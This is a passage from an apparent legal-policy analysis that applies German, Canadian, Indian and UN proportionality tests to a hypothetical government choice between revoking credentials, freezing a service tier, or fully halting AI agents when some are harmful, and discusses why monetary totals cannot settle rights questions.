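Under the German version of the necessity test, a less restrictive alternative defeats a measure only if it is equally effective. Revocation and the freeze both miss some harmful agents, so the full halt passes this step and the court moves on to balancing. The government would then have to justify halting about 13,000 more lawful agents for each additional harmful one it stops. It would almost certainly fail if the harm were a day of financial damage. A German court that applied the test loosely, as in the case about puffed-rice sweets, might treat the freeze's 97% effectiveness as close enough and reject the full halt at the necessity step.

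Combining measures can change the result. Thirty-six harmful agents are outside the tier. If the company has identified the credentials of all 36, it can revoke them and freeze the tier, stopping all 1,200 harmful agents without halting any more lawful ones than the freeze alone would. The full halt would then fail the necessity test even in its strict German version. If the company has identified none of the 36, the combination does no better than the freeze alone. The draft requires officials to consider combinations in the order because they cannot know whether a full halt is necessary without asking how many of the 36 the company has identified.

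On Ramana's reading, the Canadian formula favours revoking credentials because this halts no lawful agents. Revocation would leave 240 harmful agents running and cost $4.4 million more than the freeze. It is unclear from the formula whether stopping 80% of the harmful agents is enough.

Under Bilchitz's version, all three measures would stay on the list because each substantially achieves the aim. The court would then compare their effectiveness with their effects on users. The freeze, combined with revocation outside the tier, looks best, especially if the company can exempt essential services. A judge who knew that the tier's new customers included several clinics might reasonably prefer to revoke the known credentials first and watch the other agents for an hour. India's Supreme Court, which draws on this version, would probably reason similarly.

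OHCHR's rule against blanket shutdowns does not mention AI agents. If a court extended it to them, the rule would forbid a full halt no matter how much harm each agent missed by a narrower halt would cause, even if those agents were about to disable a city's water supply.

### Why the totals cannot settle a question of rights

The $200 average does not show who bears the loss. Suppose 50 of the lawful agents on the tier book transport for dialysis patients. In the table, they add $10,000 to the cost of the freeze, about as much as 50 agents that compare hotel prices. A court protecting the right to life has to ask whether those patients can reach the hospital, however favorable the total is for everyone else.

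Measuring harm in money also gives more weight to people who have more of it. Stopping a bond trader's agent may cost thousands of dollars, while stopping one that reads letters aloud to a blind pensioner may cause no recorded financial loss. An official who tried to minimise total financial loss would protect the trader first. But the pensioner's access to information has at least as strong a claim under Article 19 of the Covenant, which does not make the right depend on income.

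Nor can a favourable total cure a lack of power. The freeze would still be unlawful if the wrong minister ordered it.

A judge can use the calculation to test an official's claims. An official who orders a full halt on financial grounds has to defend a figure above $2.6 million per missed agent, and the judge can ask where it came from. If the official says the 36 agents might kill someone, the judge can ask how, and how likely that is. She should not need to put a dollar value on that life before deciding whether the danger justifies stopping nearly half a million lawful agents.

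Compensation only partly solves the problem. Paying every lawful user on the frozen tier $200 would cost a government about $5.8 million, and might largely make up for a business's lost day of sales. But money could not restore the lost time to a journalist whose agent stopped on the eve of an election, before it had finished checking a leaked document.
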